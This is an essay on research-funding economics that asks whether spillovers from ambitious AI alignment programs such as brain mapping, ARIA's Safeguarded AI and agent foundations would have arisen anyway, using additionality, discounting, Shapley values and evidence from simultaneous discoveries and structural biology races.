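# Would the Byproducts of Ambitious AI Alignment Programs Have Appeared Anyway?

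## What it means for a byproduct to be additional

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Most of it deals with systems that exist today, but a few programs have more distant goals. They try to emulate a brain, prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, or develop a theory of how an ideal artificial agent would reason. Such a program is an alignment moonshot, meaning that it would do a great deal to make AI safe if it worked, but probably will not fully work. Supporters therefore tend to add a second argument for funding it, that even a failed moonshot leaves behind tools, datasets and theorems that people outside the program can use. These byproducts, or spillovers, count in a program's favour only to the extent that the program caused them, and other people may have been about to produce the same things.

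*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne, 2025) proposes that the US Congress spend $150 million over five years on connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections, for five small-mammal brains. The alignment motive is that engineers might learn to design better reward signals for AI by studying the circuits that reward mammals for bonding or parenting. The paper also lists benefits unrelated to alignment. Drug developers would get an atlas of brain circuits, and designers of neuromorphic chips, which are laid out to imitate the brain, would get a wiring template that might save energy.

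The drug-discovery benefit hardly needs the alignment motive. Medical funders were already considering a map of the whole mouse brain, and Marblestone and Payne's reading list includes a 2023 report on the subject from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Chip designers also have reason to cut electricity bills whatever happens to alignment. The alignment motive matters more for the choice of animals. Besides a male and a female mouse, the plan covers the monogamous prairie vole, the territorial tree shrew and the naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Marblestone and Payne picked them for their contrasting social instincts, and a medical funder who wanted one good mouse map would have little reason to map the other species. The same budget would therefore buy some things that other people already wanted and some that perhaps nobody else would have funded, and a list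 of benefits does not separate the two.

### Three families of programs

This proposal belongs to the brain mapping and emulation family. The family's most ambitious goal is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works. Some alignment researchers hope that an emulated human mind would have human values. Others, including Marblestone and Payne, want only to learn how the brain steers its own learning. Both kinds of work produce microscopes, image-analysis software and maps, which neuroscientists want for their own reasons. The US government's BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, has paid for such tools for medical and scientific reasons.

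The provable-safety family relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification. Its best-funded example is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program that started in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. It is funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder with unusual freedom to pursue long-term goals. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 the program's director had changed course, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a program centred on an open-source toolkit for AI-assisted verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. The toolkit might once have been considered a byproduct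 but is now the main product, and software engineers had wanted one for decades.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an artificial agent would ideally reason and make decisions. One question is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much to define the field. The field's spillovers are theorems and concepts, which can be developed without a laboratory, so any logician, economist or computer scientist with the right question in mind could in principle arrive at them too.

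### Forms of additionality

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred, or not as soon or in the same form, without the program. Measuring it requires a counterfactual baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. The economist Simon Dancer gives an example in the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a British manual for housing and regeneration schemes that the government has since withdrawn as out of date. Employment in a district rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 over ten years of a public scheme, but would have risen to 15,000 without it. The gross change is 12,000 jobs, of which 5,000 are additional. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000 without the scheme, then the scheme added 15,000 jobs, more than the whole visible increase. Counting everything that has appeared since a program began can therefore overstate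 or understate the program's effect.

For research byproducts, additionality comes in four forms, with a fifth case in which there is none:

- Wholly new output: nobody else would have made the thing at all. A naked mole-rat connectome might qualify.
- Acceleration: somebody else would have made it, only later. The program deserves credit for the years in between, during which people could use the thing early, and for nothing after that.
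- Larger scale: the program produces more of something that would have existed anyway, say five brain maps where there would have been one.
- Direction effect: the program leads people to make a different version. A map of the reward circuits deep in the brain, in place of another piece of cortex, is a direction effect even if the total volume of mapped tissue stays the same.
- None: the same thing would have arrived at the same time and in the same form.

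These categories are close to official British usage. The Homes and Communities Agency adopted another department's definition, which counts activity as additional if it happens at all, on a larger scale, earlier, or for a particular target group because of an intervention. The agency added better quality to that list. The direction effect has a precedent in writing on research policy. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* urged evaluators to examine how public money affects the "conduct and direction" of company research as well as its amount.

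The vocabulary of additionality grew out of a practical worry about research subsidies. When a government pays a company to do research, nobody can tell whether the company would have done it anyway. Evaluators first looked for input additionality, which means that a firm spends more of its own money on research than it otherwise would have, and output additionality, which means extra results such as products or sales. In 1995 a group of researchers added behavioural additionality, a change in how the firm conducts its research. According to Gök's *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, they were reacting against a habit of treating the firm as a black box, with money going in and products coming out. Gök also found at least four meanings of the term in the literature, only some of which require the change to last.

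All three ideas also apply to mission-led science. SfTI, a New Zealand research program, counts input additionality as occurring when a mission attracts co-funding or leads other projects to align with its own. An example of behavioural additionality would be a mathematician who learns to use a proof assistant (software, such as Lean, in which people write proofs and a computer checks them) on an alignment grant and keeps using it for unrelated work. That byproduct would not appear in a list of publications.

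In practice, these forms often occur together. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, used a survey of companies that had applied to Austria's industrial research fund. Some had lost a bid, so Falk could compare guesses about what companies would do without funding with what they did. Of 421 firms that had lost a bid, 31% cancelled the project (full additionality) and 22% went ahead without changes (no additionality). The remaining 47% carried out a revised version, so for them "would it have happened anyway?" had no yes-or-no answer. Most firms in this group took longer over the project and did it on a smaller scale, and 40% lowered their technical demands. These shares should not be carried over to alignment research, or even to the fund's successful applicants, whose projects may have been better to begin with.

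Falk's comparison is also a reason to be careful with testimony. Among firms that had never lost a bid, only 15% said they would have gone ahead unchanged without the subsidy, while 22% of rejected firms did. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. But Falk points out that applicants have an interest in the subsidy's survival, and the staff and donors of a moonshot have a similar interest in the moonshot's survival.

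### Deadweight and displacement

British officials use the term deadweight for the part of an outcome that would have happened anyway. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009) draws on figures from more than 280 evaluations of local and regional development schemes. At the regional level, deadweight averaged 43%, and about half of the gross effect remained after all adjustments. "About half" is a poor rule of thumb for research programs, because deadweight in individual cases ranged from zero to 98% and the schemes were for business support, training and regeneration. The Homes and Communities Agency rates default values that nobody has checked against the case at hand as "not adequate", and prefers that appraisers build a specific account of what would have happened otherwise.

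Even an output with no deadweight displaces other outputs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, defines displacement as the extent to which gains in one place are offset by losses nearby, as when a subsidy draws businesses from a neighboring district. In research, the displacement that matters most is between projects. It is the loss of what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. If a logician joins an agent-foundations group, the papers she would have written at a university should be counted as losses against the group's output.

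The size of this loss depends on what people would otherwise have done. Treasury officials must normally assume that whoever fills a new job leaves another one elsewhere in the economy, unless they have compelling evidence and a chief economist's signature. A similar assumption seems a sensible starting point for specialists such as connectomics engineers, who are few and have plenty of other work to do. It is less convincing for someone who left, say, a trading firm and entered research because of the alignment problem. That person also gave up other work, but it probably wouldn't have produced a theorem.

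Additionality does not measure a byproduct's worth. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills report warns that a project with high returns and low additionality may be better value than one with low returns and high additionality. Bringing a very useful brain map forward by two years could easily do more good than creating a dataset that nobody else wanted because it was of little use. Luukkonen, in *Additionality of EU framework programmes*, made a related complaint about evaluators who apply the concept as a matter of routine, and classified publicly funded research by its strategic value as well as its additionality.

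### Three counterfactual questions

"Without the program" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about byproducts comes from people using different meanings. Gök compares history to a tree that branches at every decision. A counterfactual goes back to one fork and follows the other branch. For an alignment moonshot, there are at least three forks to choose from.

The grant question is what would have happened if a funder had not made one particular grant. In that scenario, the rest of the program continues, and other donors might step in. This is the right question for someone deciding whether to make the grant.

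The program question is what would have happened if the program had never existed. Its team and agenda would be gone, but other people who care about alignment would remain and might take up some of the same work. Anyone judging an institution's record needs to answer this question.

The motive question is what would have happened if nobody had cared about alignment. It matters for broad claims such as "alignment research gave the world this tool". Without that motive, every program that depended on it would disappear, while programs that could have been justified on other grounds would survive in some altered form.

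The answers do not necessarily get larger at each step from the grant to the motive. Suppose Congress funds the brain-mapping plan from the start of 2028 and the plan stays on schedule, producing a mouse map at the end of the second year and maps of the other species in the fourth. The remaining dates below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Mouse map | Naked mole-rat map |
|---|---|---|
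| Congress makes the grant | 2029 | 2031 |
| Congress does not make the grant | 2032 | 2035 |
| The program never exists | 2036 | 2040 |
| Nobody cares about alignment | 2033 | never |

If Congress refuses, the team spends three years finding a medical charity to pay for the mouse map, and later finds an alignment donor to pay for the mole-rat map. If the team never forms, a slower academic consortium maps the mouse, and some other group interested in alignment maps the mole-rat. In a world without alignment concerns, however, much the same engineers could have formed a team for medical reasons. They would then finish the mouse map sooner than the consortium would, but nobody would commission the mole-rat map. So the grant brought the mouse map forward by three years, the program by seven and the alignment motive by only four. The grant brought the mole-rat map forward by four years and the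 program by nine, and without the alignment motive that map would never have been made.

With numbers like these, a supporter who says the program saved seven years and a sceptic who says a mouse map was coming without any help from alignment would both be right. It would be a mistake to conclude from either claim that the grant achieved nothing or that the map would never have existed without alignment research.

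ARIA judges additionality before it funds a program. Each program must seek a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is, in wording quoted by Ammann, "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Few funders require additionality so explicitly. But the test relies on the funder's own forecast, and it applies to the program's goal as a whole. A new mathematical language for modelling power grids, brains and software together might well need ARIA even if one of the proof tools built along the way did not. The test also doesn't show whether the work depends on an interest in alignment, because an agency with no such interest could pass it by funding the same verification work for cybersecurity.

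ARIA has already revised its judgement once. The program had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning machine-learning models to work with its tools. When AI companies' models improved faster than expected, ARIA concluded that specialised AI systems were no longer the best use of the money and moved it to the toolkit. ARIA did not describe the change in terms of deadweight, but the logic is much the same, because companies were going to build capable models anyway.

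## Calculating the value a program added

By the time ARIA moved its £18 million, AI companies had already shown what their models could do. More often, we don't know whether or when a rival version of a byproduct would have appeared, and the value of the program's contribution depends on how likely that was.

### The value of arriving earlier

Suppose a program releases software that saves its users £10 million a year, and call this yearly benefit B. Economists give less weight to later benefits, multiplying a benefit t years away by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. If the software stays equally useful forever, the discounted benefits add up to B/r, or £333 million at a discount rate of 3%. This is the gross value, which a supporter gets by crediting the program with all of the software's benefits.

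In any given year, though, the program makes a difference only if users would otherwise still lack such software. Let S(t) be the chance that, without the program, nobody else would have produced it by year t. Weighting each year's benefit by that chance gives the added value:

Added value = ∫ B · e^(−rt) · S(t) dt, from the release date (t = 0) onwards

The simplest model of S(t) uses an independent arrival rate, λ, the yearly rate at which someone else would produce the byproduct if the program did not. If λ is constant, S(t) equals e^(−λt) and the average wait for a rival is 1/λ years. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(r+λ)t), and the integral equals B/(r + λ). Possible rivals therefore have the same effect on the result as adding λ to the discount rate.

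| Arrival rate λ | Average wait for a rival | Added value | Share of the £333m gross value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | £200m | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | £43m | 13% |
| 1 | 1 year | £9.7m | 3% |

At a rate of 1, the chance that a rival appears within a year is 63%, not 100%, because the wait is sometimes shorter than average and sometimes much longer. At a rate of 0.2 the chance is 18%, and at 0.02 it is 2%.

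Charities that try to speed up government action use a simpler version of this calculation, with one guessed date in place of S(t). If a rival would have arrived after exactly T years, the added value is B(1 − e^(−rT))/r. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP, 2021) tested paint in Malawi and took the results to the national standards bureau, which agreed to enforce a lead limit it had never applied. LEEP assumed that enforcement would otherwise have begun eight years later, but wrote, "This is a guess." On that assumption, the work cost $14 for each year of healthy life saved, or the equivalent in income. The cost would be $21 if the delay were four years and $12 if it were twelve. Later years add less to the result, partly because LEEP discounts at 4%.

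A guess about when something would have happened anyway is easier to defend when the rival is a known organisation with a timetable. *Lookback* (2025), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, re-examines a $5 million grant it had recommended to bring a malaria vaccine to parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell expected that Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, would otherwise support the same rollout a year later, in January 2024. When GiveWell asked afterwards, a Gavi official called that date a conservative estimate of the earliest possible start, while World Health Organization staff thought late 2023 might have been feasible. Few alignment byproducts have a single rival with a schedule, so it is usually more honest to give a range of possible dates than one date.

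### A small chance that nobody else was coming

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that other people were close behind the program (λ = 1) and a 10% chance that hardly anyone else was interested (λ = 0.02). The expected added value is 0.9 × £9.7 million plus 0.1 × £200 million, or about £29 million. About 70% of that comes from the case she considers unlikely.

She would miss this if she averaged the two arrival rates first. The average is 0.902, which gives an added value of only £10.7 million. That figure is too low because added value rises steeply as λ approaches zero. Even if a sceptic is right that somebody would probably have made the byproduct within a year or so, most of the program's expected contribution can still come from the possibility that nobody would have made it for decades.

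The estimate therefore depends mostly on the chance of that slow case. Each percentage point adds £1.9 million, so the estimate is £19 million at a 5% chance and £48 million at 20%. Mistakes about the fast case matter much less. If the close rivals were six months behind on average instead of a year, the expected value would fall only from £29 million to £24 million. An evaluator with limited time should therefore ask first whether anyone else wanted the byproduct at all, and then how far behind they were. She can start with the record of how often independent rivals turn up.

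The unlikely case matters less when the byproduct goes out of date. Suppose the software loses usefulness at 10% a year, as research software easily might. Adding that 10% to r and λ in the denominator reduces the gross value to £77 million and the expected added value to about £15 million, a little under half of which comes from the slow case. A theorem does not lose usefulness in this way, so the chance that nobody else would have proved it matters more.

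It matters more when the byproduct does not exist yet. The figures so far start on the day of release, which suits a program that has already delivered, but a funder deciding today has to allow for the risk that a rival will finish first. If the software will take four years to build, the fast case is worth less than £0.2 million today, because somebody else will almost certainly have built the software by then. The slow case is still worth £164 million. The expected value is about £17 million, 99% of it from the slow case. Anyone who funds a moonshot for byproducts several years away is in effect relying on nobody else making them.

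### Subtracting what the program displaced

The evaluator then subtracts displacement, which can be valued in the same way. In the middle case, where λ is 0.2, the software adds £43 million. If the team would otherwise have built a smaller tool worth £3 million a year, which other people would have produced at a rate of 0.12, that tool would have added 3/(0.03 + 0.12), or £20 million. The program's net contribution is therefore about £23 million. An evaluator who instead subtracted the smaller tool's gross value of £100 million would wrongly conclude that the program had done harm.

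The program also adds value by freeing rivals who would have finished the job to do something else. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, counts this as one of two benefits of research, along with the earlier solution. The essay multiplies the freed money by a factor V, since other people may spend it less well than the evaluator would, and suggests 0.8 for a malaria vaccine. If a rival would have spent £5 million completing the software, the expected discounted saving at λ = 0.2 is £4.3 million. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves £3.5 million, which raises the program's net contribution to £27 million. Cotton-Barratt judged that freed resources would rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two, and that they matter most when a solution was coming soon anyway.

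Evaluators often leave out displacement. LEEP acknowledges that its later analysis of 13 countries omits what its staff time and funding would otherwise have achieved, although the money might well have gone to other effective projects. The Malawi analysis also omitted this, but it did count half of the government money that officials redirected to paint regulation, on the assumption that they would otherwise have spent it less effectively.

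The value a moonshot added should be calculated by taking the value of everything it produced, including any progress towards its main goal, and subtracting the value of the projects it displaced. This loss should be subtracted only once, from the total. If a program had five byproducts, subtracting the loss from each of them would count it five times. If donors were going to fund the main goal anyway, the only cost that belongs to a byproduct is that of the extra work needed to make it usable by outsiders, such as writing documentation.

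### Valuing a change of direction

A direction effect is worth the difference in added value between two versions of the product. Suppose a laboratory maps the brain's reward circuits instead of a piece of cortex. The reward-circuit map is worth £5 million a year and the cortex map £10 million. However, other laboratories would map the cortex in about two years on average (λ = 0.47), but would take about 14 years to map the reward circuits (λ = 0.07). Making the reward-circuit map now adds 5/0.10, or £50 million, and putting off the cortex map costs 10/0.50, or £20 million. The change of direction is therefore worth £30 million, even though the reward-circuit map is worth less per year.

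If nobody else would ever make either map, the same choice loses £167 million, because the laboratory produces £5 million a year forever instead of £10 million. So whether a direction effect is positive or negative can depend on what other people would have done.

The calculation changes when the two versions compete for the same users. Researchers who want to combine their work may all settle on one file format or one library of mathematical definitions. If a program's library is worth £10 million a year and the one researchers would otherwise have used would have been worth £9 million, the program added £1 million a year. If users never switch, the total is £33 million, a tenth of the gross value.

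### Two programs with a claim to the same byproduct

Suppose two programs independently produce the same tool, worth £100 million. If either program had not existed, users would still have had the tool. Each program's marginal effect, the difference that removing it alone would make, is therefore zero, even though together they produced something valuable. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time.

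Suppose one program builds a microscope, another writes the software to read its images, and a brain map worth £100 million needs both. Each program can truthfully say that the map would not exist without it, and so claim the full £100 million. A funder who adds the two claims together will count £200 million of value from a £100 million map.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide the total so that the shares add up. Imagine that the programs join a project one at a time, and record how much the total rises as each one joins. A program's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of joining. For n programs, the share of program i is:

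φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

Here v(G) is what a group of programs G would achieve without the rest, |G| is the number of programs in the group, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty group. Two programs can join in two orders. If either program is sufficient, the first to join adds £100 million and the second adds nothing. If both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds £100 million. In both cases, each program's average over the two orders is £50 million.

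| Situation | Marginal effect of each | Sum of marginal effects | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either program is sufficient | £0 | £0 | £50m |
| Both programs are necessary | £100m | £200m | £50m |

Shapley values give unequal contributors unequal shares of the credit. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity pays for $1 million of bed nets. A government department would have paid for $500,000 of them if the charity had not, and had no other use for the money. The charity adds $1 million if it joins first and $500,000 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, $750,000. The department gets the remaining $250,000 of credit even though it spent nothing.

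Sempere defends the formula by pointing to four properties. The shares always add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get the same amount, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares in separate projects can be added. No other formula has all four, though someone who doesn't care whether credit adds up has less reason to want them.

### The dispute over using Shapley values to fund projects

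Sempere wants funders to maximise their Shapley value per dollar, as well as use Shapley values to divide credit afterwards. Suppose twenty people can each do 10 units of good alone, or can all join a project that produces 100 units but fails if anyone is missing. Each person reasons that if the others join, joining makes a difference of 100 units. If they all join, they produce 100 units in total instead of the 200 they would have produced separately. Each person's Shapley value from joining is only 5 units, so people who maximise Shapley value would work alone and do more good.

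*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar argument using the example of three teams developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. The three marginal effects add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each funder counted only its own team's 12.5%, all three might refuse to pay for a vaccine that was well worth having.

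The main objection predates the proposal and comes from Parfit (1984), who argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that people should consider the difference their own act makes instead of giving each participant a fixed share of a joint result. Philosophy Now retells one of his cases, in which a fifth rescuer joins a mission that would save a hundred miners without her. Her equal share would be 20 lives, but she saves nobody by joining and should go where she is needed. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) quotes another case, in which a mission to save a hundred people needs all four possible rescuers, but one of them could save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the mission is 25 lives, so a rescuer who compared shares would leave to save the fifty and let the hundred die.

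Parfit was attacking equal shares. The Shapley formula is more refined, but it also gives equal shares to people whose contributions are interchangeable, so the same difficulty arises with the two programs above. Each has a Shapley value of £50 million whether either is sufficient or both are necessary, but closing one would lose nothing in the first case and £100 million in the second. A funder deciding whether to close one needs to know how much would be lost.

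In the discussion under the vaccine essay, a reader pressed this point with an example in which a prize is worth 8 units and each team that tries for it incurs a cost of 2. The expected net gain is 2 with either one team or two. A third team would raise the expected prize by only 1 and add a cost of 2, so it should stay out. But when three teams are deciding, each has a Shapley value of one third of a unit after costs, so all three would go ahead if a positive value were enough reason to take part. Vasco Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that teams should also compare it with their other options. That comparison keeps the third team out only if it has a better option.

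Much of the disagreement is about whether other people have already decided. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested using Shapley values only while the other parties' decisions are still "live". If nineteen of Sempere's twenty people have irrevocably committed to the joint project, the twentieth should join, because joining adds 100 units and working alone adds 10. If nobody has committed, each person's choice may affect the others' choices, so treating those as fixed is a mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that apparent failures of marginal reasoning disappear once people correctly predict how others would respond. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* accepts Ord's distinction but adds that a large funder never really moves last, because other funders watch it and adjust the following year.

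Marginal effects seem the better guide to a funding decision, provided the funder includes these responses. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize, or to avoiding counting the same £100 million in two annual reports. *Shapley values an introductory example* notes that no way of assigning credit is mathematically "correct", so the choice depends on what the credit is for.

For claims about alignment research as a whole, a simpler way to avoid double counting is to imagine removing all the programs at once. If either of two alignment programs alone would have produced a tool worth £100 million, and nobody else would have made it, each program has a marginal effect of zero but the alignment motive has an effect of £100 million. Parfit likewise held that an act can matter morally as part of a set of acts even when it makes no difference on its own.

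### Marginal and average impact

The vaccine example also shows why a good record does not by itself justify more funding. The first team raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. The average is about 29 points, more than twice what the third team adds. A donor who used the average to decide whether to fund the third team would overestimate its effect.

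There is the same gap between the value per pound of a program's past spending and that of its next grant. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem with one more dollar is k/z, where z is everything spent on it so far and k is a constant, so each doubling of spending adds the same chance of solving it. Suppose each doubling after the first £5 million adds byproducts worth £20 million. Once total spending reaches £80 million, it has doubled four times, and the extra £75 million has added £80 million of value. That averages about £1.07 per pound, but the next pound adds only 36p.

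The £1.07 that a supporter might quote is the value the program added, whereas the value the grant added is 36p, or less if other donors would have replaced the grant.

Cotton-Barratt's version of the calculation values an extra dollar of funding by how much sooner it brings a solution. In a field that would spend $50 million in the year it solves its problem, one extra dollar now brings the solution forward by one fifty-millionth of a year. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes annual spending of $5 billion, annual benefits of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. Each extra dollar would then be worth about $22 to society. The inputs are illustrative, and the result applies to fusion research in general, without accounting for some teams being better than others.

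Diminishing returns are also an assumption. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises the marginal reasoning that effective altruists use to compare charities, because it relies on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. Research often produces its benefits in lumps. Half a proof may be worth nothing, and a brain map may be of little use until it covers an entire circuit. The last £5 million spent on such a project can add far more value than the average £5 million, and the first £5 million adds none if no one funds the rest.

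### When the program changes the arrival rate

The formula requires the arrival rate in a world without the program, but an evaluator can observe only the world with it, where the program may have changed how many rivals there are and how hard they work.

Scooping is the clearest case, because researchers often stop when they see that another team has published or is about to. With the 10% and 90% chances used earlier, three years without a rival would raise the probability of the slow case from 10% to 68%, but only if the potential rivals had kept working as they would have without the program. If they gave up on the day of release, the absence of a rival is not evidence for the slow case, and an evaluator who takes it as proof that nobody was interested will overstate the program's contribution.

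An announcement can also harm users. Suppose a rival drops a project because a well-funded moonshot has promised the same software, and the moonshot delivers it two years later than the rival would have. Users lose about £19 million of benefits, although the public record shows a successful byproduct and no competitor.

Inspiration has the opposite effect. A program can persuade other people that a problem is interesting, and some of them may solve it. An evaluator who counts those people as independent rivals will set λ too high and understate what the program did. A program may add value this way without producing the byproduct itself. If it raises the rate at which others produce the software from 0.02 to 0.05, the expected discounted value of that software rises from £133 million to £208 million. The program has then added £75 million, less the value of whatever it displaced.

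A program can change how much other funders spend. Cotton-Barratt's main calculation assumes "unresponsive funding", which means that other funders spend the same amount whatever the program does, until somebody solves the problem. Cotton-Barratt says their spending could instead rise or fall, and guesses that they would respond little at first, then perhaps add some money as the work attracts attention, and finally withdraw some as the remaining opportunities get worse. GiveWell has looked for such withdrawal in malaria funding. According to *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, GiveWell does not regard its own funding as additional if the Global Fund, a large international health funder, gives less because GiveWell's donors give more.

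The arrival rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a cheaper microscope or AI systems that can do the same work. S(t) can include such a change if the evaluator anticipates it. Suppose λ is 0.02 for the first five years and then jumps to 1. The added value of the £10 million-a-year software is then £52 million, about a quarter of the £200 million it would be if λ stayed at 0.02.

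## What simultaneous discoveries show

The usual argument for a high arrival rate rests on historical cases of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same result. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by only a few hours. If most results are like this, someone else was probably about to produce most of an alignment program's byproducts.

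### The historical lists

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published the best-known early list of simultaneous discoveries in 1922. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery they could find between 1420 and 1901. They found 148, most of which fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, says they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

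The sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He assembled 264 cases, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein, and argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that the discoveries needing special explanation are singletons, those that only one person ever makes. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton saw singletons as multiples that somebody forestalled. Part of Merton's evidence was that scientists worry about priority because they expect rivals. He also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other people later found without his help.

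Cavendish's unpublished papers are a good test of whether others would have made the same discoveries anyway, because an unpublished result can't discourage a rival from looking for it. But rediscovery can take decades. Cavendish had observed what we now call Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. A program that released such a result 46 years early would deserve most of the credit for it, even if someone else would eventually have found it independently.

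Lemley makes a similar case about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of important inventions show that two or more teams arrived at almost all of them at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

All these surveys start from inventions that became famous or discoveries that somebody is known to have duplicated. They leave out the much larger number of results that one person found and nobody else was looking for. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?*, arguing that a list of simultaneous discoveries proves they can happen but can't show how often they do.

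The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to use multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, to estimate how many discoveries had only one finder. In the late 1970s he proposed that many people attempt each discovery and that each person has a small chance of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k finders is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!, where μ is the average number of finders. The model predicts μ/3 triple discoveries for every double one, so a list that records how many people made each discovery is enough to estimate μ. Simonton's estimates were around one. At that value, 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. A person who makes a discovery has a 37% chance of being its only finder. On this account, multiples are common because many people try, and no particular discovery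 has to be inevitable.

The simple version of the model assumes that every discovery attracts the same amount of interest. Suppose instead that 100 possible discoveries have an average of one finder each and another 900 have an average of 0.02. About 26 of the first group would become multiples, and probably none of the second. A historian who listed the multiples would estimate μ at one, which is far too high for the other 900 discoveries. The model also covers only the number of finders, not when they would have arrived, so it can't be used to estimate λ.

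### Races in structural biology

A better estimate needs a record of everything a field produces, including abandoned work. Structural biology comes close to having one. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps each structure secret at first and releases it usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the deposit and release dates to find races, in which a second team had already deposited its own structure of a protein when the first team's was released.

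They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a pair of bound proteins seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team and released it two months earlier. The two models were nearly identical, so without the Irvine team, users would have waited about two months longer.

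On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years after the winner's. If that were the average wait for any rival, λ would be about 2.8 and almost nothing in the field would be additional. But the figure applies only to projects whose rival had already finished, and 95% of projects were in no such race. (Hill and Stein also dropped races with a gap of less than two weeks, so the true average is a little shorter.)

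Clancy uses the overall frequency of races to estimate how likely an abandoned idea is to be published by someone else. In an earlier version of Hill and Stein's data, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Based on this and evidence from other fields, Clancy assumes a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish the same idea as a given researcher. If the researcher dropped the idea and that chance stayed constant, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody published it in the next 20 years.

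For structural biology, that estimate of the yearly risk is probably too low. Hill and Stein put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 3%, and this period usually lasts a few months. A 3% chance over six months corresponds to a λ of about 0.06, and over two months to about 0.18. If the rate held for 20 years, the chance of no rival would be 30% with the lower λ and 3% with the higher one. These figures are rough, but the method has the great advantage that the rivals hadn't yet seen the result.

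Researchers are poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped at this stage at 27%, nine times the actual figure. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more willing to reply. Still, an evaluator who asks specialists whether "everyone was working on that" should expect some exaggeration.

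Many rivals are further behind. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but had not deposited a structure when the winner's came out. These teams released their structures 2.13 years later on average, which would put λ at about 0.5. But part of that delay was a response to losing. The teams added more proteins to their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. Many also used the winning structure as a template for solving their own. Without the winner, they might have finished sooner because they had no reason to broaden the project, or later because they had no template. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data.

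Averages also hide large differences between proteins. In data that Clancy reports from another of Hill and Stein's papers, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins in races also tend to matter more, and papers about them received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. According to *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but less carefully. A program may therefore have to accept lower quality to beat its rivals to a popular result, and a slower program may add value by doing the job better.

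### Evidence from other fields

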